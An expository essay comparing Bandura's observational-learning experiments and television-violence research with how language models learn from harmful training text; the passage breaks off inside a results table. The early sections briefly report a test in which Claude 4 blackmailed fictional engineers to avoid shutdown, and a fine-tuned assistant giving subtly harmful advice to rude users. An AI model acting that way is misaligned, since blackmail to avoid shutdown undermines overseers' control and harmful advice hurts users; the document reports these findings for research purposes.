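# Social learning and media-violence research as a guide to what language models learn from harmful text

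## What the comparison says, and the terms it needs

Social learning is learning by observing what other people do, how they do it and what happens to them afterwards. Psychologists have run experiments on it since at least the early 1940s. Much of the later work concerns harm, such as whether a person who watches a beating or reads about a suicide becomes more likely to do the same. A similar question now arises for language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from enormous collections of writing, in which people and fictional machines do a great deal of harm.

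Developers can delete such writing, keep it, or recontextualize it, which means rewriting it so that it explains or condemns the harm.

Harmful text is hard to delete selectively because a history of lynching and a page that celebrates lynching share much of their vocabulary. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a filter that sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic, to separate writing about a harm from writing that does harm. Most of the pages it wrongly flagged as toxic merely reported on something. Keeping some toxic text may also be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), small language models produced more toxic text as the share of posts from the forum 4chan in their training data rose. But when the researchers also steered the models' internal activity away from toxicity during writing, the model trained on 10% 4chan data produced the least toxic output.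 Harmful text can also be rewritten. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues found that a small language model trained partly on recontextualized text complied with fewer harmful requests than one trained only on the safest pages.

At least one large developer, Anthropic, thinks that stories have already made one of its language models misbehave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests in which Claude 4 blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers think the model fell back on expectations about AI behaviour that it had most likely picked up from science fiction, and they reduced the problem by training on new stories about well-behaved AI systems. This is only indirect evidence about the cause, because new stories could help even if old ones hadn't caused the problem. Still, the right choice among the three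 options depends on whether a language model learns from a depiction of harm only how the act is done, or also becomes more likely to do it.

### How a language model learns

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training compares that forecast with the token that actually came. The penalty for a poor forecast is the next-token loss:

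loss = −log (probability given to the actual next token)

Suppose a story runs "The guard turned away and she took the", and the next word is "keys". If the network gave "keys" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −log 0.25, or about 1.39 using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. Training makes many tiny changes to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss. The formula has no separate term for the theft in the story, which affects the loss only through the words that are likely to follow it.

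In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, small networks trained on clean data had an average loss of 2.60 on ordinary web text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the right token. With 10% toxic data, the loss was barely higher, at 2.62, but the networks' output was noticeably more toxic. Loss measures how well a network predicts text, and two networks with almost the same loss can behave differently.

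Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with pretraining on general text, which is by far the largest stage. Midtraining follows on a smaller set of chosen documents, and post-training then turns the text predictor into something that holds a conversation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used all three stages to train networks with 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards. They pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. For post-training they used about 2.15 million example conversations, then 270,000 pairs of replies with one reply in each pair marked as preferable. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers or actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Some dispute that midtraining is a separate stage,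 but the term is useful because it names the point at which a developer can most cheaply insert documents of its own choosing. Fine-tuning is a looser term for further training of an existing network, usually on a small dataset with a narrow purpose.

Post-training produces the Assistant, the helpful character that the network plays in conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many different characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them. If they are right, the network can still simulate the villains of the pretraining text after post-training, and something in a later conversation or in later training might bring one back. A fair amount of evidence supports this hypothesis, though some findings don't fit it.

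A network can also be exposed to text about harm without learning from it in any lasting way. In in-context exposure, the text is in the prompt, which is all the text available to the network during a conversation. It influences the reply but doesn't change the weights, and a new conversation starts without it. *Social Learning* (2023), an early attempt to apply the psychology of social learning to language models, used in-context exposure. One language model wrote instructions based on its private examples for another to follow, much as a human teacher gives verbal instruction.

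Training has a lasting effect on how a language model behaves. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The researchers then held ordinary conversations with the Assistant on subjects absent from the stories. The Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, compared with 0.9% for a version trained only on harmless stories. The Assistant never did so when the user stayed polite. The prompts in these tests contained no stories, so the example must have reached the Assistant through the model's weights.

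Even in training, a network does not learn to produce all the text it processes. The stories in that experiment were replies to a user's request for a story, and the researchers computed the loss only on the reply. The network processed the request as input but was not trained to write such requests.

### Bandura's account of learning by observation

The best-known theory of how people learn from example comes from Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University. Other theorists had explained imitation by reward, arguing that people who are rewarded for copying an act come to copy more. In *Social Learning Theory* (1971), Bandura objected that this explains why people repeat things they can already do, but not how they learn new acts. In one set of experiments from 1941, observers found a reward by following someone to the correct one of two boxes. Bandura pointed out that a light over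 the box would have worked as well, since nobody had learned a new action. People also don't perform much of what they learn by watching until days or months later, and they neither perform the act nor receive a reward while they watch.

Bandura's alternative has four parts, and a failure in any of them can prevent imitation.

The first is attention. People learn little from what they do not notice, and whom they notice depends on the company they keep, how attractive the other person is, and whether the behaviour seems to bring benefits. Bandura illustrates the effect of company by contrasting growing up among delinquent gangs with growing up among Quakers. He thought television holds attention so well that viewers learn from it without any added incentive.

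In the next step, retention, the observer has to store the act as an image or in words. A driver who turns a route into "right, left, right, right, left" will remember it better than one who relies on a mental picture of the streets. Rehearsal also helps, even when it is purely mental, so people can better remember acts they have no opportunity or permission to practise.

Reproduction means turning the stored idea into action. It requires the component skills and a body that can carry them out. A small child may know how an adult drives a car but be too short to reach the controls.

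The fourth part is motivation. A person who has noticed, remembered and mastered an act may still not do it if it would bring disapproval or no benefit. An incentive can reveal the learning at once, as it did with children who had watched an adult attack an inflatable Bobo doll.

This leads to a distinction between acquisition and performance, which is needed to interpret much of the later evidence. Acquisition means having learned how an act is done, whether or not one ever does it. Performance means doing it unprompted when the chance arises. An experimenter must let a rat run a maze to find out whether it has learned the route, but a person who has watched someone else go through can describe the turns. People may therefore have learned an act even when a study finds no imitation, and evidence that they learned it doesn't show that any of them will do it.

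What happens to the person observed mainly affects the second of these. When observers see someone punished for an act (vicarious punishment), they tend not to do it themselves. When they see someone do a forbidden thing and come to no harm, their restraint can weaken, even if nobody rewards the offender. Seeing the act rewarded (vicarious reward) gives them a further reason to copy it. Bandura thought consequences could also affect acquisition, since people watch more closely when they expect a behaviour to be useful, but he held that people could learn without any reward.

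Two more of his claims make the theory a candidate for comparison with language models. First, he claims that observers learn by basically the same process from live action, pictures or words, although words often convey less and hold attention less well. Second, he claims that observers learn rules as well as particular acts. Children who heard someone use passive sentences later produced more passives of their own, with nouns the speaker had not used. A reader of crime stories might similarly learn a general lesson about how to treat people without copying any particular crime.

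The word "model" can cause confusion because the two fields use it differently. Psychologists use it for the person whose behaviour others observe, and call the process "modeling". In AI, a model is the trained network, which in this comparison is the learner. "Demonstrator" is a safer name for the person or character who sets the example.

### Lining up the parts

With that settled, the comparison looks like this.

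| Part | In research on people | In experiments on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | A viewer, reader or listener, often a child | The network during training, and afterwards the Assistant |
| Demonstrator | The person or character whose act is on show | A character in the text, human or machine |
| Exposure | Watching, reading or hearing | Training on the text, or reading it in a prompt |
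| Depicted consequences | Reward or punishment of the demonstrator | Whatever follows the act in the text, including condemnation |
| Performance | Doing the act unprompted when the chance arises | Harmful advice or action that nobody requested |

Performance and its difference from acquisition carry over fairly well to language models, since a model may explain a fraud accurately to a novelist and never attempt one. The observer is harder to match, because during pretraining there is not yet an Assistant to observe anything, and the network learns to predict the victim and the narrator as well as the culprit. Bandura's motivation has no agreed counterpart. Reinforcement learning resembles reward, but it changes the network, whereas an incentive offered to a child brings out something the child has already learned.

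Researchers disagree about how far to take the comparison between language models and children. Maini and colleagues modelled their training data on how children are taught about violence and injustice, in lessons that provide context, but they only drew ideas from the analogy and did not test it. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) contrasts the way language models copy patterns with human imitation, which from an early age depends on understanding goals and causes. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) adds that language models train without the social surroundings in which children learn.

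The experiments do not settle it either. In *Story Imprinting*, the Assistant picked up more from characters who resembled it, especially helpful ones, which sounds like the selective imitation psychologists describe in people. However, in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a network midtrained on documents about misbehaving AI systems did worse on test questions close to those documents, but the effect mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and tasks. Neither experiment was designed to test Bandura's theory, and for now the match is best treated as a hypothesis that may hold for some rows of the table and fail for others.

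### Correlations and changes in risk

Much of the human evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities vary together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise in perfect step). Values in research on behaviour are often small and hard to judge by intuition. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so an *r* of 0.2 accounts for only 4%. The same *r* can also be described as a difference between groups. If half the children in a school watch a lot of violent television and half count as aggressive, an *r* of 0.2 means that 60% of the heavy viewers and 40% of the others are in the aggressive half. Both descriptions are correct, and people who disagree about media violence tend to use different ones.

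A correlation also leaves the cause open. Violent programmes might make children aggressive, aggressive children might prefer violent programmes, or a rough home might lead to both.

Other studies report a change in risk. If 10 people in 100,000 die of some cause each year and the rate rises by 20%, 12 die. The relative risk is 1.2, and the absolute increase is two deaths per 100,000. That is a tiny increase for any one person, but in a country of 50 million it means a thousand more deaths a year. Such estimates usually come with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval for a change in risk includes zero, the study has not ruled out that the risk stayed the same.

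A change in a rate can be given in percentage points or relative to the starting rate, and the two figures can be very different. Tice and colleagues measured how often their networks chose a misaligned action, one that goes against the legitimate intentions of developers or users, such as deceiving them. After they added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data, the rate on one set of questions fell from 45% to 9%. They call this a "36% improvement", but it is a fall of 36 percentage points, or 80% of the starting rate. Ratios can make a change look too large when the starting rate is close to zero. In *Story Imprinting*, the rate of bad advice rose from 0.9% with the harmless stories to 16%, which is an increase of about 15 percentage points, or nearly eighteenfold. If the harmless stories had produced bad advice in 1.8% of conversations, the ratio would be half as large.

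## Laboratory experiments on children who watched aggression

Bandura's distinction between acquisition and performance is based largely on experiments he ran at Stanford's nursery school in the early 1960s. Earlier studies had shown that children copy an adult who is still in the room. Bandura wanted to know whether they would also copy the adult's behavior somewhere else, after the adult had gone.

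### The 1961 experiment

*Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1961) studied 36 boys and 36 girls aged three to almost six. A teacher and the experimenter rated how aggressive each child was at the nursery. The researchers then grouped the children in threes with similar ratings and randomly assigned one child in each group to see an aggressive adult, one a calm adult and one no adult. Half of the children who saw an adult saw one of their own sex. That left only six children in each combination of child's sex, adult's sex and adult's behaviour.

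The experimenter sat the child down with potato prints and stickers, then led the adult to the opposite corner, which held a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot inflatable Bobo doll. In the calm condition, the adult quietly built things for ten minutes and ignored the doll. In the aggressive condition, the adult built things for about a minute, then attacked the doll for the rest of the time. Nobody told the child to watch, and the child had no chance to join in.

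Children punch such dolls without being shown how, so the researchers chose acts a child was unlikely to invent. The adult laid the doll on its side, sat on it and punched its nose, then stood it up, hit its head with the mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room. The adult went through this routine about three times, saying things such as "Sock him in the nose" and the harmless "He sure is a tough fella." A child who later did and said the same things had almost certainly copied the adult.

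Next the experimenter annoyed every child, including those who had seen no adult. She let the child play with some attractive toys for about two minutes, then announced that she was saving them for other children. The researchers thought that watching aggression might reduce the urge to be aggressive, and they wanted everyone to have some reason for it. The child then spent 20 minutes in another room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, crayons, a tea set and other toys. Observers behind a one-way mirror scored the child's behaviour in 240 five-second intervals, with these average results:

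| Behaviour | Child | Aggressive woman | Aggressive man | Calm woman | Calm man | No adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied physical aggression | Girls | 5.5 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| | Boys | 12.4 | 25.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Copied verbal aggression | Girls | 13.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| | Boys | 4.3 | 12.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Hitting other objects with the mallet | Girls | 17.2 | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
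| | Boys | 15.5 | 28.8 | 18.7 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| Punching the doll | Girls | 6.3 | 16.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 11.7 |
| | Boys | 18.9 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Other aggression | Girls | 21.3 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| | Boys | 16.2 | 36.7 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| Aggressive gun play | Girls | 1.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| | Boys | 7.3 | 15.9 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 14.3 |

Of the 24 children who had seen an aggressive adult, 22 performed the novel acts. Their average score for copied physical aggression was about 12.7, compared with 1.1 for children who had seen a calm adult and 1.6 for those who had seen no adult. About a third of them also repeated the harmless remarks, which no child in the other groups made.

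The children clearly learned a particular way of being aggressive from the demonstration, but the evidence that they became more aggressive in general is much weaker. The groups did not differ reliably in punching the doll or in gun play. Children who had watched an aggressive adult showed more of other kinds of aggression than those who had watched a calm one, but not reliably more than those who had watched no adult.

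Watching the calm man seems to have made children less aggressive. They scored lower on several measures of aggression than children who had seen no adult, while the calm woman made no detectable difference. Bandura and colleagues warned that picking out subgroups like this can turn up differences due to chance. Children who had seen either calm adult also spent more than twice as long sitting quietly as those who had seen an aggressive one.

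Boys copied more physical aggression than girls, particularly from the man. Girls copied more verbal aggression from the woman than boys did, but each group had only six children, so that difference could be due to chance. The children had views about who should fight. One said of the aggressive woman, "That's not the way for a lady to behave." A boy said of the man, "I want to sock like Al."

The man who played the male demonstrator scored all 72 sessions. He usually hadn't been told which group a child was in, but he could tell from the copied acts, which could have biased his scoring. A second observer scored half the sessions, and their scores correlated above 0.9, but that observer could see the copied acts too.

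### Films, a cartoon cat and a winner

In 1963 the same researchers compared live and filmed adults. Bandura explains in *Learning through modeling* that they were testing whether children imitate less the further a demonstrator is from reality. Some children watched an adult attack the doll in person, some watched the same adult on film, and others saw the adult dressed as a cartoon cat on a television screen. One control group saw nothing. Another saw a film in which the adults stayed calm and left the mallet and doll alone, to check whether the sight of the toys alone made children use them.

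The filmed adult taught the novel acts as well as the live one did. A textbook from Texas Wesleyan reports that live adults were more effective, but that contradicts Bandura's own account. Children copied the cartoon cat less than the live adult, but all three demonstrations raised total aggression by similar amounts, so the children who watched the cat must have shown more aggression that they hadn't copied. Bandura called the cartoon "a somewhat weaker teacher but an equally effective disinhibitor." A demonstration can teach children new acts, and it can also loosen their restraint about acts they already know.

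Neither experiment had tested what happens when the aggressor is punished. In another study that year, Bandura and the same two colleagues randomly assigned 40 boys and 40 girls to four groups. Two groups watched a five-minute programme in which a man behaved aggressively in a playroom with another man. One of these groups saw him triumph, and the other saw him severely punished. A third group saw the two men play vigorously without aggression, and the fourth saw no programme. Each child then spent 20 minutes in a playroom while a hidden rater, who did not know what the child had watched, scored imitation.

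*Vicarious Reinforcement is a Result of Earlier Learning* (Cigales, 1995), a doctoral dissertation that reviews these studies, reports that children who had seen the aggressor win imitated more than those in any other group. Children who had seen the aggressor punished scored low, but they may have either not learned the aggression or learned it without performing it. The researchers recommended further work to determine which.

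### The second test in 1965

Bandura showed 33 boys and 33 girls a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll. Each child saw one of three endings. In the first, another adult praised the attacker as "a strong champion" and gave him sweets. In the second, the other adult scolded him and hit him. In the third, the attacker was neither rewarded nor punished.

The child then spent ten minutes in a room with a Bobo doll and other toys, with no instructions. Children who had seen the punishment imitated fewer of the aggressive acts than children in the other two groups, and the difference was especially large among girls. Children who had seen the reward imitated about as many acts as those who had seen no consequence.

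The experimenter then addressed the gap left by the 1963 experiment by offering each child treats and stickers for showing what the adult in the film had done. Imitation rose in all three groups, among both boys and girls, and the difference between the groups disappeared. *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, gives the obvious interpretation that all the children had learned the acts, but those who had seen the punishment had held back from performing them. Macmillan's psychology textbook compares this with latent learning in animals, which stays hidden until there is a reason to use it.

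This is good evidence that the children in the punishment group knew more than they had shown. A child can't reproduce an unusual attack for a sticker without having learned it. It is less certain that they had learned exactly as much as the others, because a small difference could easily go unnoticed with only 22 children in each group.

The punishment came after the children had seen the whole attack, so it could hardly have affected how closely they watched it. A viewer who knows from the start that the villain will lose might watch differently, but the experiment did not test that.

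The second test also does not explain why the children held back. It offered a reward, but an adult also asked for the behaviour, which implied permission. Children who had feared punishment might have acted because they now had permission, while those who had seen no point in attacking a doll might have done it for the sticker. In either case, the children must have remembered the acts, so the test still supports the claim that they had learned them.

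In the 1961 experiment, girls copied less physical aggression than boys, but they had not necessarily learned less. That experiment had no rewarded test, and when girls were offered rewards in the 1965 experiment, many copied acts that they had not copied in free play.

### How reliably does seeing punishment restrain people?

Other experiments also suggest that seeing someone punished restrains observers, while seeing someone rewarded does little to encourage them. In an experiment that Cigales reviews, Walters, Parke and Cane (1965) told young boys not to touch some toys. Some of the boys then watched a film in which a six-year-old disobeyed the same instruction and was punished, rewarded, or neither. The boys were then left alone with the toys. Compared with boys who had seen no film, those who had seen him punished disobeyed less often, and those who had seen him rewarded or go unpunished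 disobeyed no more often.

The pattern also appears with harmless behaviour. Dubner (1973) showed girls a film of someone drawing. Girls who saw the drawing rewarded went on to draw more than girls who saw no film, but no more than girls who saw the drawing go unrewarded.

The best overall estimate of how seeing punishment affects observers comes from Malouff, Thorsteinsson and colleagues (2009), who combined 21 samples with 876 participants. Observers who saw someone punished for a behaviour did it less than control groups, with an average effect of *d* = 0.58. Here *d* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.58 means that about 72% of the control group did the behaviour more than the average person who had seen the punishment. The effect appeared whether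 the demonstrator was live or filmed and whether the punishment was severe or mild.

This effect is moderate, and many people who see a behavior punished will still imitate it. The estimate also measures whether people perform the behavior, not whether they learned it.

### What hitting a doll can show

A Bobo doll is a toy for hitting, and in the 1961 experiment even children who had seen no adult model punched it, with average scores of 11.7 for girls and 15.7 for boys. Using punches as evidence of learned violence therefore means counting a good deal of ordinary play. To address this, the researchers counted unusual acts separately, which works well for showing that children learned something.

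The Bobo doll experiments are weaker evidence that the children learned to be violent. In a 1990 replication, children who had never encountered a Bobo doll were up to five times as likely to imitate the aggression as children who had. Some of them may have taken the adult's behaviour as a demonstration of what the unfamiliar toy was for.

The children may also have guessed what the adults wanted. In *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*, Galanaki and Malafantis (2022) imagine a child asking "What do they want from me?" after adults lead the child through unfamiliar rooms, attack a doll and take the good toys away. They suggest, from psychoanalytic theory, that children identify with a threatening adult to feel less threatened, but acknowledge that research data do not support this. Bandura had considered a similar idea and thought it unnecessary. Children in the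 1961 experiment readily copied adults who were more or less neutral towards them, and children in an earlier study had copied aggression equally from a warm adult and a less warm one.

The simpler worry, that the children were guessing how they were supposed to behave, is harder to dismiss. The 1961 experiment partly answers it, since the children had their own activity and nobody told them to watch the adult. The adult had also left before the children were tested, although the experimenter stayed in the room and tried to look busy with paperwork. Frustration and strange surroundings can't explain the difference between the aggressive and calm groups, because both groups experienced them. But a child could still have taken the adult's attack as a hint about how to behave in this odd place. The different film endings don't rule this out, since a scolding is an even clearer hint. Guessing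 can't explain away the children's knowledge of the acts, however, because a child who copies an unusual act to please an adult still has to remember it.

A more serious limit is that the free-play test came soon after the demonstration, with little more than a change of room and a couple of minutes with the forbidden toys in between. The 1961 test took place in a separate building, and many children thought they had left the nursery grounds, so it showed that the behaviour could carry over to a new setting. It did not show that the behaviour would last until the following month, let alone become a disposition, a stable tendency to act that way across situations.

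Finally, hitting a doll differs from hurting a person because the doll feels no pain and the child doesn't have to overcome sympathy for a victim. The children also invented new ways to attack the doll, which Galanaki and Malafantis regard as evidence that they were playing. As defenders can reply, someone can learn a technique on a dummy and use it later on a person, but whether a child would do so depends on restraints that these experiments hardly tested. Laboratory measures of aggression in adults raise a similar problem.

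The objections therefore barely weaken the evidence that children learned aggressive acts by watching them, but they make it risky to use the free-play scores to predict violence outside the laboratory.

### An observed reward as a cue

Behaviour analysts, who explain behaviour by its consequences, accept that children imitate rewarded people more readily than punished ones, but they object to calling this "vicarious reinforcement". They define a reinforcer as something that follows a person's own act and makes that act more likely in future. A reward to somebody else comes before the observer acts, so it can't reinforce the observer's act.

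On one account, seeing another person rewarded is a cue about which actions will be rewarded. A child who has often succeeded by copying a successful playmate learns that a playmate's reward is a good sign. Seeing someone punished can become a warning in the same way. Direct reward might also teach children to copy in the first place. In an experiment that Cigales describes, Poulson and Kymissis (1988) had mothers praise ten-month-old babies for imitating ten actions with toys. The babies also began to imitate five other actions, although nobody praised them for doing so.

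Cigales tested the cue interpretation in two experiments in which preschool children chose between green and yellow paper shapes. In the first, 32 children worked in pairs. Each child began with 20 choices without feedback to show which colour they preferred, and the researchers then made the less popular colour the target where possible. While the partner watched, one child made 40 choices and received cheerful praise for picking the target colour and a sad "No, that's wrong" for the other. Afterwards both made 20 more choices without feedback.

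The children who had received the praise went from choosing the target 40% of the time to 86%, and those who had only watched went from 41% to 79%, a statistically similar rise. Watching was enough to change their choices, as Bandura would expect. It was still unclear whether it worked because of what the children had learned before the experiment.

Cigales could not control everything in the children's past, so the second experiment gave each child a short new history of being praised for choosing a particular colour. All 48 children took turns being trained and watching their partner. Half had a partner who was rewarded for the same colour as they were, and half had a partner who was rewarded for the opposite colour, so that copying the partner would mean giving up the choice that had earned them praise.

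In the final test, children with a matching partner chose their own trained colour 87% of the time, and those with a mismatched partner did so 75% of the time. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Most children in the mismatched group stuck with what had worked for them, despite seeing another child praised for the opposite choice. Cigales concluded that an observed reward does not cue imitation when it conflicts with the observer's own experience.

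However, the effect of a mismatch depended on the order of training and watching, and it was detectable only among children who were trained first. The partner's more recent example may have led some of them away from their own colour, but Cigales found no conclusive explanation.

The experiment also lacked a condition in which children watched someone choose a colour without any reward, so it can't separate the effect of seeing the reward from that of seeing the choice. The training combined praise for one colour with disapproval for the other, so either could have kept the children choosing the praised colour. The experiment does show that direct experience usually outweighs an example that contradicts it, but not that examples work only because of earlier direct experience.

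Better support comes from studies in which children repeatedly saw others rewarded but received no reward themselves. Deguchi, Fujita and Sato (1988) showed six children a film of a child earning tokens for pressing buttons. When only the filmed child received tokens, imitation started high and then fell quickly. In a puzzle experiment by Ollendick, Dailey and Shapiro (1983), children who saw a partner praised did as well as the partner at first, but their performance then declined, and some complained, saying things like "Look at me too." A cue should lose its effect in this way when it stops predicting anything. Bandura's experiments could not have revealed the decline, because the children watched once and were tested soon afterwards.

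The evidence is mixed. In a study by Arenson (1976), children who had watched someone earn sweets later did better at the task than children who had earned sweets themselves, which a simple cue account does not predict. Cigales suggests that the second group may have had enough sweets or grown tired of the task. Rice (1976) tried to train children to reverse the usual rule by copying acts that had been punished and avoiding those that had been rewarded. The children found this much harder than following the usual rule. Rice took this as evidence against the cue account, while Cigales replied that the children had to unlearn years of experience with the usual rule.

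The larger difficulty for the cue interpretation is that cues do not by themselves explain how a child learns a new act, such as sitting on a doll and hitting its nose. They can explain when a child uses a known act, such as pointing at a coloured shape. *Social learning through associative processes* (2019) presents a computational theory of social learning based on associations and direct experience, but the theory can't produce new skills learned purely by watching. Generalized copying, as in the babies' experiment, might help behaviour analysts explain why a child tries to copy something new, but it leaves open how the child stores an act that nobody has yet rewarded.

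The two sides differ less about performance than their terms suggest. Bandura also thought that an ending influences children by changing what they expect to happen if they imitate. The cue interpretation adds that this expectation depends on experience and can fade. If so, seeing a wrongdoer punished should restrain people only while they believe the same could happen to them, and they will still know how the wrong was done.

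## How television frames violence, and which framings raise imitation

The children in Bandura's experiments watched one attack, and the researchers chose how it ended. On ordinary television, the attacker may be a hero or a criminal and may or may not have a good reason. The attack may lead to an arrest or a death, or be treated as a joke. The National Television Violence Study, carried out by researchers at four American universities between 1994 and 1997, counted how often each of these portrayals appeared.

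In *National Television Violence Study*, an encyclopedia article on the project she worked on, Barbara Wilson recounts that Senator Paul Simon and other politicians called on the cable industry in 1993 to examine the violence in its programming. The cable trade association then gave $3.3 million for an independent study. The results reflected badly on the industry. Congressman Edward Markey later remarked that a study begun to stop the V-chip, a blocking device for television sets, had become one of the best arguments for it.

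### Sampling and coding

A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, analysed the entertainment programmes. Each year from October to June, they picked programmes at random from 23 channels, between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m., until they had a composite week for each channel. Over three years they sampled more than 8,000 hours, while earlier studies had typically covered 80 to 120 hours, mostly on the three big networks. Because the team drew single programmes instead of whole weeks, a war or a school shooting could not distort the sample much. They left out sport, breaking news, game shows and a few other types.

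The researchers defined violence as physical force, or a credible threat of it, intended to harm a living being physically. They excluded insults but included the visible aftermath of violence that happened off screen. They analysed violence at three levels: the incident (one perpetrator against one target), the scene (a run of connected incidents, such as a bar fight) and the whole programme. A percentage of scenes therefore can't be compared directly with a percentage of programmes.

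More than 50 undergraduates coded the programmes each year, after about 60 hours of training. They worked alone, and every week half of them coded the same programme as a check. Wilson reports agreement of at least 80% on nearly all measures. *Violence on American Television* (Hwang, 2001), a reanalysis of the third year's data, gives a typical agreement score for each measure, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.91 for whether an act was justified and 0.90 for humour, but only 0.74 for whether a character was good or bad and 0.70 for how much pain the victim showed. Coders also differed over where one incident stopped and the next began. On a typical test programme, about two thirds of them were within 20% of the most common incident count.

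Even perfect agreement would only establish what was on the screen. Content analysis counts portrayals and doesn't measure viewers, as Wilson points out. The final report, as quoted in Education Week (1998), went further and claimed to show "conclusively" that when television portrays violence, the "likely effect is to contribute to the learning of aggression." Counts can't show that effect, and the researchers took the direction of each effect from earlier experiments, then used their counts to estimate how common the risky portrayals were. If one of those experiments was misleading, the estimate of risk would be wrong even if the count was right. The sample also represents what the channels broadcast, so a programme that hardly anyone watched counted as much as a hit.

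### The eight features

The team settled on eight features of a portrayal that earlier research had linked to imitation or to other harm.

**Attractive perpetrators.** Viewers are thought to copy characters they admire. In a 1983 experiment by Liss, Reinhardt and Fredriksen, which Hwang reviews, children who had watched violent superheroes acted more aggressively immediately afterwards than children who had watched a violent cartoon without superheroes. In a 1996 study by Hoffner, children aged seven to twelve wanted to resemble kind and helpful characters, and whether a character used violence made no difference.

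"Good" characters, including those who were both good and bad, began nearly 40% of the violent incidents. Hwang found purely good perpetrators in 4,731 of the third year's roughly 16,000 incidents, or about 30%.

**Violence that seems morally justified** is thought to encourage aggression, and unjustified violence may discourage it. The evidence is more complicated, and the experiments are described more fully below.

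**Weapons.** Guns and knives are thought to raise aggression by bringing violent ideas to mind. The best-known evidence comes from Berkowitz and LePage (1967), who found that angry students gave another person more electric shocks when guns lay nearby. Those were real guns in a laboratory, so the result may not hold for guns on a screen. A gun appeared in about one in four violent portrayals.

**Extent and graphicness.** Long or bloody violence is thought to increase imitation, frighten viewers and dull their reactions. The study cites Lefkowitz and colleagues (1977) and Swart and Berkowitz (1976) for this. More than 60% of incidents involved repeated blows or shots, but only 5 to 6% of violent scenes were graphic.

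Realistic violence is thought to influence viewers more than fantasy violence does, a claim based on experiments by Thomas and Tell (1974) and Atkin (1983). Coders counted fiction as realistic if its events could happen in the real world. The distinction may not hold for small children, since Bandura's cartoon cat raised their total aggression about as much as a live adult did.

**Reward and punishment.** The researchers treated violence that is rewarded or goes unpunished as riskier than violence that someone condemns. They cited Bandura's 1963 film, in which an aggressor either wins or is punished, and a 1978 experiment by Lando and Donnerstein. Grouping rewarded with unpunished violence fits the laboratory evidence fairly well, because seeing an aggressor rewarded usually raises imitation little more than seeing him go unpunished. In 71% of violent scenes, nobody showed remorse, criticised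 the violence or penalised it at the time.

The view that showing a victim's suffering reduces imitation rests on two experiments Baron published in 1971. About half of all violent incidents on television showed no harm or pain, although more than half involved force that would kill or disable someone in real life. Only 15% of violent programmes showed lasting effects on the victim's family, friends or community.

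Showing blood is supposed to raise the risk and showing suffering is supposed to lower it, but a close-up of a wound shows blood and often suffering too. *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997) treated the lack of graphic violence as good news and the lack of consequences as bad news, yet a broadcaster who cleans up a fight usually removes both the gore and the consequences.

Humour is thought to make violence look rewarding and less serious, a claim the study cites to Berkowitz (1970) and Baron (1978). About 40% of violent scenes contained humour. Coders recorded it whenever a character meant to amuse anyone, including himself, so the figure covers a killer's wisecrack as well as slapstick.

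The coders also judged whether each violent programme as a whole had an antiviolence theme. A programme qualified if its characters considered alternatives to violence, its main characters repeatedly discussed the harm violence does, it stressed the victims' pain, or punishments clearly outweighed rewards throughout. Fewer than 5% of violent programmes met any of these criteria.

### Justified violence

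Most experiments on motive follow the same plan. An accomplice of the experimenter insults a volunteer or gives him electric shocks. The volunteer then watches a filmed boxing match and gets a chance to shock the accomplice. The researchers keep the film the same and vary the story that introduces the fight.

In an early experiment, Leonard Berkowitz and Russell Geen (1967) found that angered volunteers gave stronger shocks if they had heard that the boxer beaten in a film deserved it. This supports the claim that such framing makes viewers feel freer to attack. Their 1966 paper, *Film violence and the cue properties of available targets*, was more concerned with whom viewers attack. As Berkowitz and LePage explain the idea, a person who has annoyed the viewer draws stronger attacks if something, such as a shared name, links him to the victim in the film.

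Geen and Stonner (1972), in *The context of observed violence*, tested whether it matters that the violence succeeds. Eighty male students each received either two shocks or ten from the accomplice, supposedly as a verdict on their opinions. Ten shocks made them angrier. All of them then watched the same six minutes of the film *Champion*, in which one boxer savagely beats another, after hearing one of four introductions. Afterwards they punished the accomplice's mistakes in a learning task, choosing a shock from 1 to 10. These were the average choices:

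| What the men heard about the fight | Men who had received ten shocks | Men who had received two |
|---|---|---|
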